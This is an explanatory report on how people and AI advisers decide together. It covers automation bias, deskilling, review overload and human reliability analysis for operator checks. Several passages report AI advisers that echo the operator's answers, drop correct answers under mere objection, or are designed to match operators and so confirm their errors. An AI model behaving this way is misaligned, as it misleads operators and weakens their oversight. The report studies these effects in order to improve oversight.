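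Operators can also take the lack of a message as reassurance. If a screen shows nothing both when the classifier finds no crack and when it can't judge the photograph, an inspector may treat an unjudged casting as a cleared one. The screen should show a separate "no advice" message when the classifier can't judge the photograph.

### When the adviser is a language model

A language model gives its advice in prose, which can sound certain whatever the evidence. Wolczynski and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), some of them at OpenAI, for the point that developers mostly optimise AI systems to respond every time, even when the response is unlikely to be right. Many tests reward this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

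Wolczynski and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, in which a model's first-person expressions of uncertainty could reduce overreliance when people looked up information. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" need the same check as numerical confidence. A designer should collect the model's answers to cases with known outcomes and see whether the hedged answers are wrong more often than the rest. If they aren't, the hedging only makes operators doubt good answers.

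A language model may also adapt its answer to what the operator has already said. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently, but when doctors answered first, the model received their answers along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent in 29 matched cases where the model went first. Its suggested next steps overlapped completely with the doctor's in 52 per cent of cases when the doctor went first and 24 per cent when the model did.

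The sample was small, and the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial. The analysis also doesn't show whether the repeated diagnoses were wrong. But if the model copied them from the doctor, its agreement was not independent confirmation, and a doctor who became more confident because of it was counting the same opinion twice. The software can easily prevent this by sending the case to the model without the operator's answer, storing the result, and showing it once the operator has answered.

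Operators can also dispute a language model's answer, and the model may withdraw it. A withdrawal is evidence of error only if the model withdraws a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose the model is right in 70 of 100 disputes and withdraws 60 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers. It then withdraws 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The withdrawn answers are right 70 per cent of the time, as often as the ones it keeps, so an operator who assumes that a withdrawn answer was wrong will usually be mistaken.

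Before the system goes into use, a designer can measure how readily the model gives in to objections. Testers object to one batch of answers they know are right and another they know are wrong, using the same wording and no new evidence, and compare how often the model changes its answer in each batch. Once the system is in use, the screen can keep the model's original answer visible after the discussion, so that the operator can see when the answer has changed and ask whether a new fact or only an objection preceded the change.

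### Switching between a matching and a correcting model

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, February 2026) proposes an AI adviser that is designed to agree with its operator on some cases, although unwanted agreement is a fault in an adviser that should be independent. The proposal is based on the idea that people trust an AI less when it contradicts them on cases where they feel confident, and may then ignore it on cases where they need help. The system therefore has two models. The aligned model learns to predict the operator's own answer on cases where the operator is usually confident, and the complementary model learns to give the right answer on the rest. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident.

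The argument depends on a simple model of the operator. When confident, the operator ignores the AI. When unsure, the operator follows it with probability r, where

r = 1 − share of confident cases on which the AI disagrees with the operator

Suppose an inspector is confident about 60 castings in 100 and right on 54 of them, and unsure about the other 40 and right on 20. A correcting model would be right on 36 of those 40, but it disagrees with the inspector on 40 per cent of the confident cases, so the inspector follows its advice on the unsure cases only 60 per cent of the time (r = 0.6). The pair gets 54 + 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 20 = 83.6 castings right. If a second model handles the confident cases and disagrees on only 5 per cent of them, the inspector follows the correcting model's unchanged advice on the unsure cases 95 per cent of the time (r = 0.95), and the pair gets 54 + 0.95 × 36 +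 0.05 × 20 = 89.2 right.

Amin and colleagues tested the system on 4,054 photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated the human decisions using accuracy and confidence data from a pilot study with real people. Human accuracy without AI was 65.1 per cent.

| AI system | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
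| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between aligned and complementary models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching gave the most accurate pair, 4.2 points ahead of the best single model. But the switching system alone was right on 82.6 per cent of the photographs, so adding the simulated person lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The pair achieved augmentation without complementarity. If the law allowed it, using the system alone would have been better on these photographs. Amin and colleagues also stopped training the individual models early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for a human contribution, so the gain might be smaller with the strongest models.

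The assumption about trust matters more than the accuracy figures. In the simulation, a confident operator always ignores the AI, so nothing is lost when the AI repeats the operator's confident mistakes. A real inspector might reconsider if the classifier disagreed, but an aligned model would remove that chance and make the inspector's errors look confirmed. In the casting example, six of the 60 confident judgements are wrong, and the aligned model would repeat most of them. Amin and colleagues have not yet tried the system with people making live decisions. Such a trial should count the confident errors separately and tell operators that some of the advice is a prediction of their own answer, since operators who discovered this for themselves might stop trusting the rest.

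## Keeping operators attentive and skilled

Most of the experiments on arranging a case lasted a single session. But an inspector who works beside a classifier for a year sees it classify thousands of castings correctly, which can change how the inspector works.

An inspector shows automation bias when they pass a cracked casting because the classifier labeled it sound. Complacency means checking a machine's output too little, as when an inspector who used to turn over every casting now turns over one in five. A decline in vigilance, which happens even without a machine's advice, leads an inspector to miss more cracks at the end of a two-hour watch than at the start. A designer needs to know which problem the plant has, because a rest break may restore vigilance but does little for an inspector who trusts the classifier too much.

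### The classic experiments

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied vigilance in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step a second round a blank dial, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The double jumps were easy to see and recognising them took no expertise, so the decline came from the prolonged watching.

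*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment on complacency by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants steered a cursor and managed fuel by hand while an engine display occasionally showed a malfunction. They detected 70 per cent of the malfunctions when they also handled the engine task themselves, but less than 40 per cent when an automated system handled it and they only had to notice its failures. Pilots doing the same monitoring detected less than 60 per cent.

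Handing control to a machine doesn't always make people worse at noticing faults. Gawron also describes a simulator study in which 15 professional pilots landed in zero visibility. They missed some failures on the axis they were flying by hand but none on the axis the autopilot controlled. One explanation, from the engineer William Rouse, is that doing a task helps people detect faults if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use them. By this reasoning, an inspector who handles each casting may notice more faults than an inspector who watches a screen, unless the handling leaves too little attention to spot them.

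Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, demonstrated both forms of automation bias in a simulated flight task. All participants had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Participants with the aid made omission errors, missing events that it failed to announce. They responded correctly to these events 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for participants without the aid. They also made commission errors, following the aid's recommendations about 65 per cent of the time when the gauges contradicted them.

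### The same errors with AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found commission errors among specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
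|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures overstate the harm of bad advice because the comparison is with good advice, not unaided reading. Wrong suggestions were also frequent in the study. If a real product were wrong on 3 cases in 100, the accuracy gap for very experienced readers would mean about one fewer correct rating per 100 mammograms.

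Other recent experiments had similar results. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0 per cent when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the AI switched on, but their confidence was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, compared aided and unaided participants, which the mammography study did not do. In an air-traffic task, participants with a decision aid were more accurate than those without one when the aid was correct, and made more errors when it was wrong.

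A second automated aid may not catch the failures of the first. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes another air-traffic simulation, in which one aid highlighted aircraft that might conflict and another automated more of the task. Keeping the highlighting could help when only the more automated aid failed. When the highlighting failed too, participants were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention.

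A language model's confident prose may strengthen automation bias. The review *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that fluent advice makes people less likely to work out an alternative. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested a similar concern.

### Bainbridge's argument

Automation bias and complacency affect how operators use the skills they still have. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation also erodes those skills. Her argument, which concerned process plants and aircraft, has six steps.

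1. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which means watching the machine and taking over when it can't cope.
2. The machine is most likely to need help in abnormal situations, which demand more skill than routine ones.
3. Skills fade without practice, and the machine now does the work that used to provide it.
4. Someone who takes over needs an up-to-date picture of the situation, as Fitts and colleagues had warned in 1951.
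5. People are poor monitors, as the same 1951 report argued, so they may notice the trouble late.
6. The operator of a very reliable system may therefore be badly prepared on the rare occasion when it fails, and the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge added that the problem can stay hidden for years, because the first operators of an automated plant learned their skills before the automation arrived.

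Mackworth's results support the fifth step. The fourth step matters less in some AI work, such as contract review, where the reviewer can usually stop and read the contract again. The commentary *AI and the ironies of automation* points out that operators of industrial plants may have only seconds to prevent an accident, and advises caution in applying Bainbridge's recommendations to AI agents that do office work.

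The first step fits deferral well, since the AI handles the easy cases and sends the operator the hard ones. It fits less well when the operator still judges every case, as when a radiologist using an AI reads as many scans as before. But examining a spot the AI has marked doesn't give the same practice as searching an unmarked image, so the third step could still apply to searching.

Gawron describes an experiment with 30 maritime students that supports this distinction. Some students diagnosed disturbances in a ship's systems with an interactive tool that made them enter the relevant values, and others used a fully automatic one. Both tools gave the same advice, but students with the automatic tool took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters removed the tools, students who had used the interactive one solved problems in a more structured way.

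### The colonoscopy study

The best-known test of Bainbridge's argument with modern AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the live video. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

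The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

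This before-and-after study can't show that AI caused the fall in detection, because it included no centres that went without AI over the same months. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, so heavier workloads could have lowered detection. The patients may have changed too, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex.

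The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt, because doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of those 734, which is also below their earlier rate of 28.4 per cent without AI. Either the doctors' own searching got worse by more than the AI could make up for, or something else lowered detection in both groups.

Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and searched less carefully when it didn't. A few reminders might be enough to break that habit, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it. Until then, the Polish result is a good reason to monitor how operators perform without AI, but not an estimate of how much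 skill other operators will lose.

### Why a better AI can leave more errors uncaught

The number of wrong answers that get past the operator depends on two rates:

uncaught errors = AI's errors × (1 − share that the operator catches)

Improving the AI lowers the first quantity but can also lower the share that the operator catches. These invented figures are for 1,000 cases.

| AI's errors | Operator catches | Uncaught errors |
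|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 30 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 50 | 30% | 35 |

In both lower rows, the operator misses a larger share of the better AI's errors than the 30 per cent missed in the top row, but the number of missed errors rises only in the bottom row. Halving the AI's errors makes the process worse only if the share the operator misses more than doubles, which can't happen if the operator was already missing more than half.

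Operators check less as automation improves. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled experiments in which people could check an alarm system against other information. The more often the system's alarms were correct, the more often people acted on them without checking. Likewise, the more often the system was correct when it stayed silent, the more often people accepted its silence without checking. Gawron reports that Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected a smaller share of an automated system's failures when the system was more reliable.

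Checking less can be sensible. If a check takes one minute and reveals 80 per cent of errors, and an uncaught error takes an hour to fix, checking is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong on more than about 2 per cent of cases, since 0.8 × 0.021 × 60 minutes is about one minute. The calculation changes if somebody else has to deal with the error. A reviewer who is paid by the case loses earning time on every check, but the customer or patient suffers the consequences of a missed error.

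But operators also reject too much good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, for the finding that people working with AI performed worse than the AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues also found. The article suggests this happens because people want to contribute something, underestimate the system and trust human judgement more. It argues that the bigger risk today is failing to make full use of very capable systems.

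Several experiments support this view. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants had an aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. They used the 60 per cent aid almost as well as possible. The two more reliable aids improved their performance, but they wasted much of the value of the 96 per cent one. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants also used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. In Starke and Baber's *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, only participants who were told that the system was 100 per cent reliable followed it systematically in a fraud-detection task.

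An operator can accept too many wrong answers and reject too many right ones at the same time, as the knee radiologists did. With a very accurate AI, the rejected right answers can easily outnumber the accepted wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right on 960 cases in 1,000. An operator who catches half of its 40 errors but overrides 5 per cent of its right answers corrects 20 cases and spoils 48. Telling that operator to be more sceptical would probably increase both numbers.

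### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" to mean not acting when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance because operators come to doubt the alarm. Misses reduce reliance because operators learn that the alarm can stay silent during a real problem, so they must keep watching the raw information.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested this with student pilots who did a tracking task resembling flight control while watching a traffic display for aircraft on conflicting courses. An alert that was right 75 per cent of the time helped them. In one experiment it made as many misses as false alarms, and in the other four times as many false alarms as misses. The table gives the alert's record over 80 aircraft with simple on-off alerts.

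| | Equal errors | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Alerts that were correct | 78% | 72% |
| Silences that were correct | 71% | 82% |

Pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms and fewer misses, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. Fewer misses probably let them spend less time watching the traffic display. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers can justify accepting more false alarms to avoid misses.

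That conclusion may not carry over to rare problems. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on conflicting courses, so most alerts were still correct. In the earlier batch of 10,000 castings, 792 of the classifier's 887 alarms were false, but only five of the 9,113 castings it cleared were cracked. The inspector would correctly learn that about nine in ten alarms are false and that cleared castings are almost always sound. The inspector may then dismiss real alarms and pay least attention to the cleared castings, including the five that are cracked.

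A miss is also harder to notice because nothing draws attention to it. In a simulator experiment described by Gawron, pilots failed to detect 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. They missed fewer failures when a caution light came on.

False alarms slow operators down as well as reducing their trust. In another of Gawron's examples, 39 maritime students checked their ship's systems more often when some alarms were false, but took longer to solve problems. An unreliable aid can still help when checking is quick. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports that boxes around possible targets improved people's visual search for targets that were present, even when the boxes were correct only half the time.

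### When AI output grows faster than reviewers' time

An operator may stop checking simply because there is too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 per cent of the pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

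Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI programs reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went.

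| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were therefore commenting on more pull requests, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. An approval without comment leaves no evidence that the reviewer looked carefully, though it doesn't prove that they barely looked, since some changes need no comment.

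The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, although it should have risen if this loss of review had let many bad changes through. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against the claim that code quality collapses when human review declines. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems people would have caught, or the skipped human reviews may have been catching little.

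He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so the measure can miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. Code review spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and the loss of that knowledge might show only when fixing a difficult fault requires someone who understands the program, much as Bainbridge would predict.

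When reviewers can't keep up, their manager has to choose between checking every change quickly and checking fewer thoroughly. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 18 changes a day thoroughly and 36 arrive. If a thorough check finds 70 per cent of errors and one that takes half as long finds 40 per cent, quickly checking all 36 finds 40 per cent of the errors, while thoroughly checking a random half finds 35 per cent. If the quick check finds only 25 per cent, thoroughly checking half is better, and choosing the riskiest half could be better still. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, setting targets for the depth of review as well as its coverage, and tracking which code people no longer read.

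### Countermeasures and what they cost

There is good evidence that rotation limits the decline in vigilance. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided most of the decline. A plant that alternated inspection with rest would need twice as many inspectors, but if they did different work instead of resting, the extra expense would come mainly from handovers and cross-training. According to Gawron's review, people also detect more when signals are longer, stronger or more frequent. Changing the signals in these ways often costs less than adding staff.

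Putting two people on the same watch is a poor substitute for rotation. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) studied social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. According to its subtitle, four eyes don't see more than two if everyone turns a blind eye. If one inspector alone would catch 80 per cent of the classifier's errors, but each of two inspectors catches only 55 per cent because the other is there, the pair catches 1 − 0.45 × 0.45, or still about 80 per cent.

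Regular work without AI addresses both complacency and lost practice. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session, and the participants detected more automation failures afterwards. This supports using short spells of manual work to restore attention, but doesn't show how much practice is needed to preserve a skill over years. Working unaided also reduces accuracy. If inspectors miss 2 per cent of cracks with the classifier and 10 per cent without it, having them inspect one casting in 20 unaided raises the overall miss rate from 2 to 2.4 per cent. A plant can avoid most of the extra misses by having the inspector answer first, as in cognitive forcing, and revealing the classifier's answer before the casting ships.

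Training on the AI's typical failures makes people check more. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based hiring, participants who had learned that the system made errors averaged 22 clicks on one set of detailed pages, compared with 12 in the control group. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision had little effect (14.5 clicks). However, people who check more can still miss errors. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who experienced an aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but this did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. A general warning may also lead operators to reject more good advice along with the bad. Examples of specific failures, such as cracks that the classifier mistakes for scratches, help inspectors know where to look. Training needs updating whenever the AI changes.

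Some inspection work already has limits on cases per hour. United States rules allow a laboratory worker to screen at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. A limit prevents the most rushed work but doesn't ensure that reviewers pay attention, and there is little direct evidence on the right limit for reviewing AI output. When AI doubles the number of cases, an organization that keeps the old limit has to double its reviewers, delay the work or let some of it through unchecked.

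Feedback teaches operators when to rely on the AI. In one of Schuler's experiments, with 25 participants in each of five conditions, people learned after each trial whether an alarm system had been right. They adjusted how often they followed or checked it, moving towards the calculated optimum. In a workplace, the main difficulty in giving this feedback is establishing the correct answers.

If managers review only overrides, inspectors will hear about every correct classifier answer they rejected but none of the wrong ones they accepted, and will probably learn to override less. The plant should therefore also determine the correct answer for a random sample of castings on which the inspector agreed with the classifier.

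## Putting the pair into a reliability analysis

A plant that has chosen its combination rule, divided its castings and trained its inspectors may still not know how often the whole line will ship a cracked part. To find out, a reliability engineer lists the ways the process can fail, estimates a probability for each and compares the total with what the plant can tolerate. Nuclear engineers developed many of the methods for including people in this kind of analysis, and much of the published work still concerns control rooms.

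### Setting a target and drawing the event tree

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a conference paper on human–AI teams in nuclear plants, starts from three questions that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The consequences largely determine how much failure is tolerable. A maker of garden tools might accept one wrong decision in 100, but Bye says nuclear process control requires failure rates of roughly one in a million.

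Bye says an AI that is right 94 per cent of the time might be good enough elsewhere, but it is wrong in six cases out of 100. To reach one failure in a million, the other safeguards could let through only one in 60,000 of those errors, and no human check is nearly that reliable. Bye therefore relies on confining the AI and backing it up. Engineers limit it to a few known inputs and outputs so that they can test it for its intended use, and a conventional shutdown system deals with the consequences if it fails. The claim that the plant is safe then depends on the conventional system.

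Most human–AI pairs have looser targets, and the operator's check can help to meet them. The engineer's work has six steps.

1. Define what counts as a failure and set a tolerable rate for it.
2. Draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever the AI or the operator can be right or wrong.
3. List the ways in which the AI, the operator and the interface between them can fail, and the causes that could make several of them fail together.
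4. Estimate a probability for each branch, given what happened on the branches before it.
5. Divide the tolerable rate among the branches, like a budget.
6. Where a branch exceeds its share, redesign that part or add a barrier. Decide what the process will fall back on when the AI is unavailable.

In an invented example, an AI judges 10,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 2 per cent wrong. An operator checks every answer. If the operator's failures are independent of the AI's, the operator misses 10 per cent of the AI's errors and overrides 1 per cent of its correct answers.

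| AI | Operator | Probability | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | 0.98 × 0.99 | 9,702 | Right |
| Right | Overrides | 0.98 × 0.01 | 98 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Overrides | 0.02 × 0.90 | 180 | Right |
| Wrong | Accepts | 0.02 × 0.10 | 20 | Wrong |

The pair makes 118 errors, or about 1.2 per cent, compared with 200 for the AI alone. The tree also shows that only 20 of the pair's errors are AI errors that the operator missed. The other 98 are correct answers that the operator rejected, so the engineer should look at the overrides before trying to improve the AI.

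### Estimating how often a person fails

Ideally the plant measures a figure like the 10 per cent in the example, but a designer often needs one before the system exists. Human reliability analysis provides an estimate in four stages. The analyst defines the task, takes a base error probability for tasks of that kind, adjusts it for the working conditions, and adjusts it again if an earlier failure makes this error more likely.

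The oldest method still in wide use is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out for nuclear risk assessment in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst breaks a job into small tasks, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, arranges them in an event tree and gives each one an error probability. Sandia National Labs also intended the final edition to help users spot equipment, procedures and working practices that make errors more likely, which may be more useful to a designer than the probabilities.

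SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis method, is quicker because it has only two base error rates, 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The analyst multiplies the base rate by a multiplier for each of eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty and work processes. Boring and Blackman explain that the multipliers typically correspond to normal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that some factors can also lower the error rate.

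human error probability = base probability × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × … × multiplier₈

Checking an AI's answer is mostly diagnosis, so the base rate is 0.01. If stress doubles it and a confusing display multiplies it by five, the operator's error probability is 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10, the figure in the example. These multipliers are illustrative. Under the NRC's guide, its analysts then adjust the result for dependence and check it against a minimum value. Analysts use minimum values because multiplying several small probabilities can produce a reliability that no real crew could achieve.

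The NRC's newer method is IDHEAS-ECA, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment. The agency says it models an action through five mental and social functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. An inspector who checks a classifier has to notice the mark on the casting, recognise it as a crack, decide to override the classifier, enter the override correctly and tell the next department. The analyst picks the ways each function could fail and the conditions that affect it. This method suits AI advice better than a single base rate does, because bad advice can affect one function without affecting the others. For example, a classifier that marks the wrong spot interferes with detection, while a persuasive explanation interferes with understanding.

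IDHEAS-ECA also separates errors of thought or action from simply running out of time. If P_c is the probability of a cognitive failure and P_t the probability that the task takes longer than the time available, then

human error probability = 1 − (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_t)

Suppose the median check takes 60 seconds and check times follow the lognormal distribution that NRC guidance recommends, with a shape parameter of 0.28. If 90 seconds are available, about 7 per cent of checks will not finish. If P_c is 10 per cent, the operator's total error probability is then about 17 per cent. With 120 seconds, the total falls to just under 11 per cent. Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the NRC is exploring a move from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA for assessing events and degraded conditions at plants.

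These figures look more exact than they are. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and continued reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. The preface to the series of NRC simulator studies that includes *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) identifies gaps in the data on dependence and on errors of commission, which here include any wrong action. A wrong override is an error of commission, so data are thin on the two quantities that matter most in the example, dependence and wrong overrides.

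An analyst also can't assume that AI will reduce the operator's workload and so improve the multipliers. Watkins and colleagues compared automation that waited for the operator's consent with automation that went ahead unless the operator objected. The second, more automated kind sometimes sped up responses, but it did not consistently reduce workload and increased it in some scenarios.

### When the operator tends to fail with the AI

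The event tree treated the operator's misses as independent of the AI's errors, but the two can fail together when the AI's advice misleads the operator or when a case is hard for both. Dependence covers both effects, whereas φ, as used earlier, described judgements that the operator and the AI made separately.

THERP has five levels of dependence. The analyst chooses one by considering how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Let k be the chance that the second task fails if it is independent of the first. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails after the first has failed. The table applies the formulas to the example, with k = 0.10.

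| Dependence | Formula | Operator misses | AI errors missed | Wrong overrides | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 20 | 98 | 1.2% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 29 | 98 | 1.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 46 | 98 | 1.4% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 110 | 98 | 2.1% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 200 | 98 | 3.0% |

With high dependence, the AI alone makes 200 errors and the pair makes 208, because the operator corrects 90 of the AI's errors but changes 98 correct answers to wrong ones. The operator's final check would still be worth having if an uncaught AI error did at least 9 per cent more harm than a wrong override.

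Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that one formula covers all five levels:

P(second fails | first fails) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0 per cent for zero dependence, 5 per cent for low, 14.3 per cent for moderate, 50 per cent for high and 100 per cent for complete. In the example, the check stops reducing errors once a exceeds about 46 per cent.

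Swain and Guttmann devised these formulas for one human action followed by another, so applying them to an AI followed by a human assumes that they also hold for that pair. According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann's handbook gave no documented basis for the values even for human actions, and they recommended revising the values as data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

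The example also assumes that wrong overrides stay at 1 per cent as dependence increases and the operator's misses rise, which affects its conclusion. This is plausible when the AI and the operator share a blind spot, such as hairline cracks, because the blind spot doesn't make the operator less likely to reject correct answers elsewhere. If the dependence arises because the operator defers to the AI, wrong overrides should fall. Reducing them in proportion, to 0.5 per cent at the high level of dependence, gives 110 + 49 = 159 errors, which is still better than the AI alone. An engineer therefore needs to know why the two fail together as well as how often.

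Yang and Park tried to measure *a* with data from student operators who took a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent power. They divided the number of trials in which both of two consecutive actions failed by the number in which the earlier one failed, then solved the formula for *a*. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's moderate level.

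These estimates are too weak to replace the old values. Each comes from only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and a pair of actions that never failed together would have been estimated at zero. Yang and Park also had to assume a value for k, and they used SPAR-H's 1 in 1,000. Their participants were students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator.

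Designers can take a tentative hint from their regression. Estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the interface, and 40 points lower when they were different types of task. These two results fit the idea of giving the inspector the casting itself rather than the photograph the classifier used. But dependence was 28 points higher when the two actions involved different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the response to it form one continuous task.

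The general formula also gives a rough figure for human–AI pairs. Shi and colleagues' unassisted raters were wrong on 37.5 per cent of all items and 63.3 per cent of those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, so a is (0.633 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 41 per cent. Raters who chose among Sonnet's proposed answers had an error rate of 79.4 per cent, which raises a to 67 per cent with the same k. Trained staff may do better than these online raters, but the figures give an engineer no reason to assume low dependence without evidence.

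Newer methods are meant to explain dependence instead of just assigning it a level. In the NRC's model, the analyst works out how the failure of one action changes the context of the next, including which mental functions and working conditions it affects. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) proposes a network of linked probabilities in place of predefined levels, with a case study of recovery from a station blackout. Both approaches make the analyst's reasoning easier to inspect, but they still need data on how people behave after a failure, which for AI advice means how operators behave after a wrong answer.

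### Spending the error budget

Suppose the plant's target error rate is 1 per cent, or 100 errors in 10,000 castings. The pair in the example misses this target even with no dependence, because wrong overrides alone account for 98 of the 100 errors allowed. One possible barrier is an ultrasonic test of every casting on which the inspector disagrees with the classifier. If the test is wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the inspector and the classifier, it gives the following results.

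| Dependence | Castings tested | Test errors | AI errors nobody disputed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 278 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Moderate | 252 | 13 | 46 | 58 |
| High | 188 | 9 | 110 | 119 |

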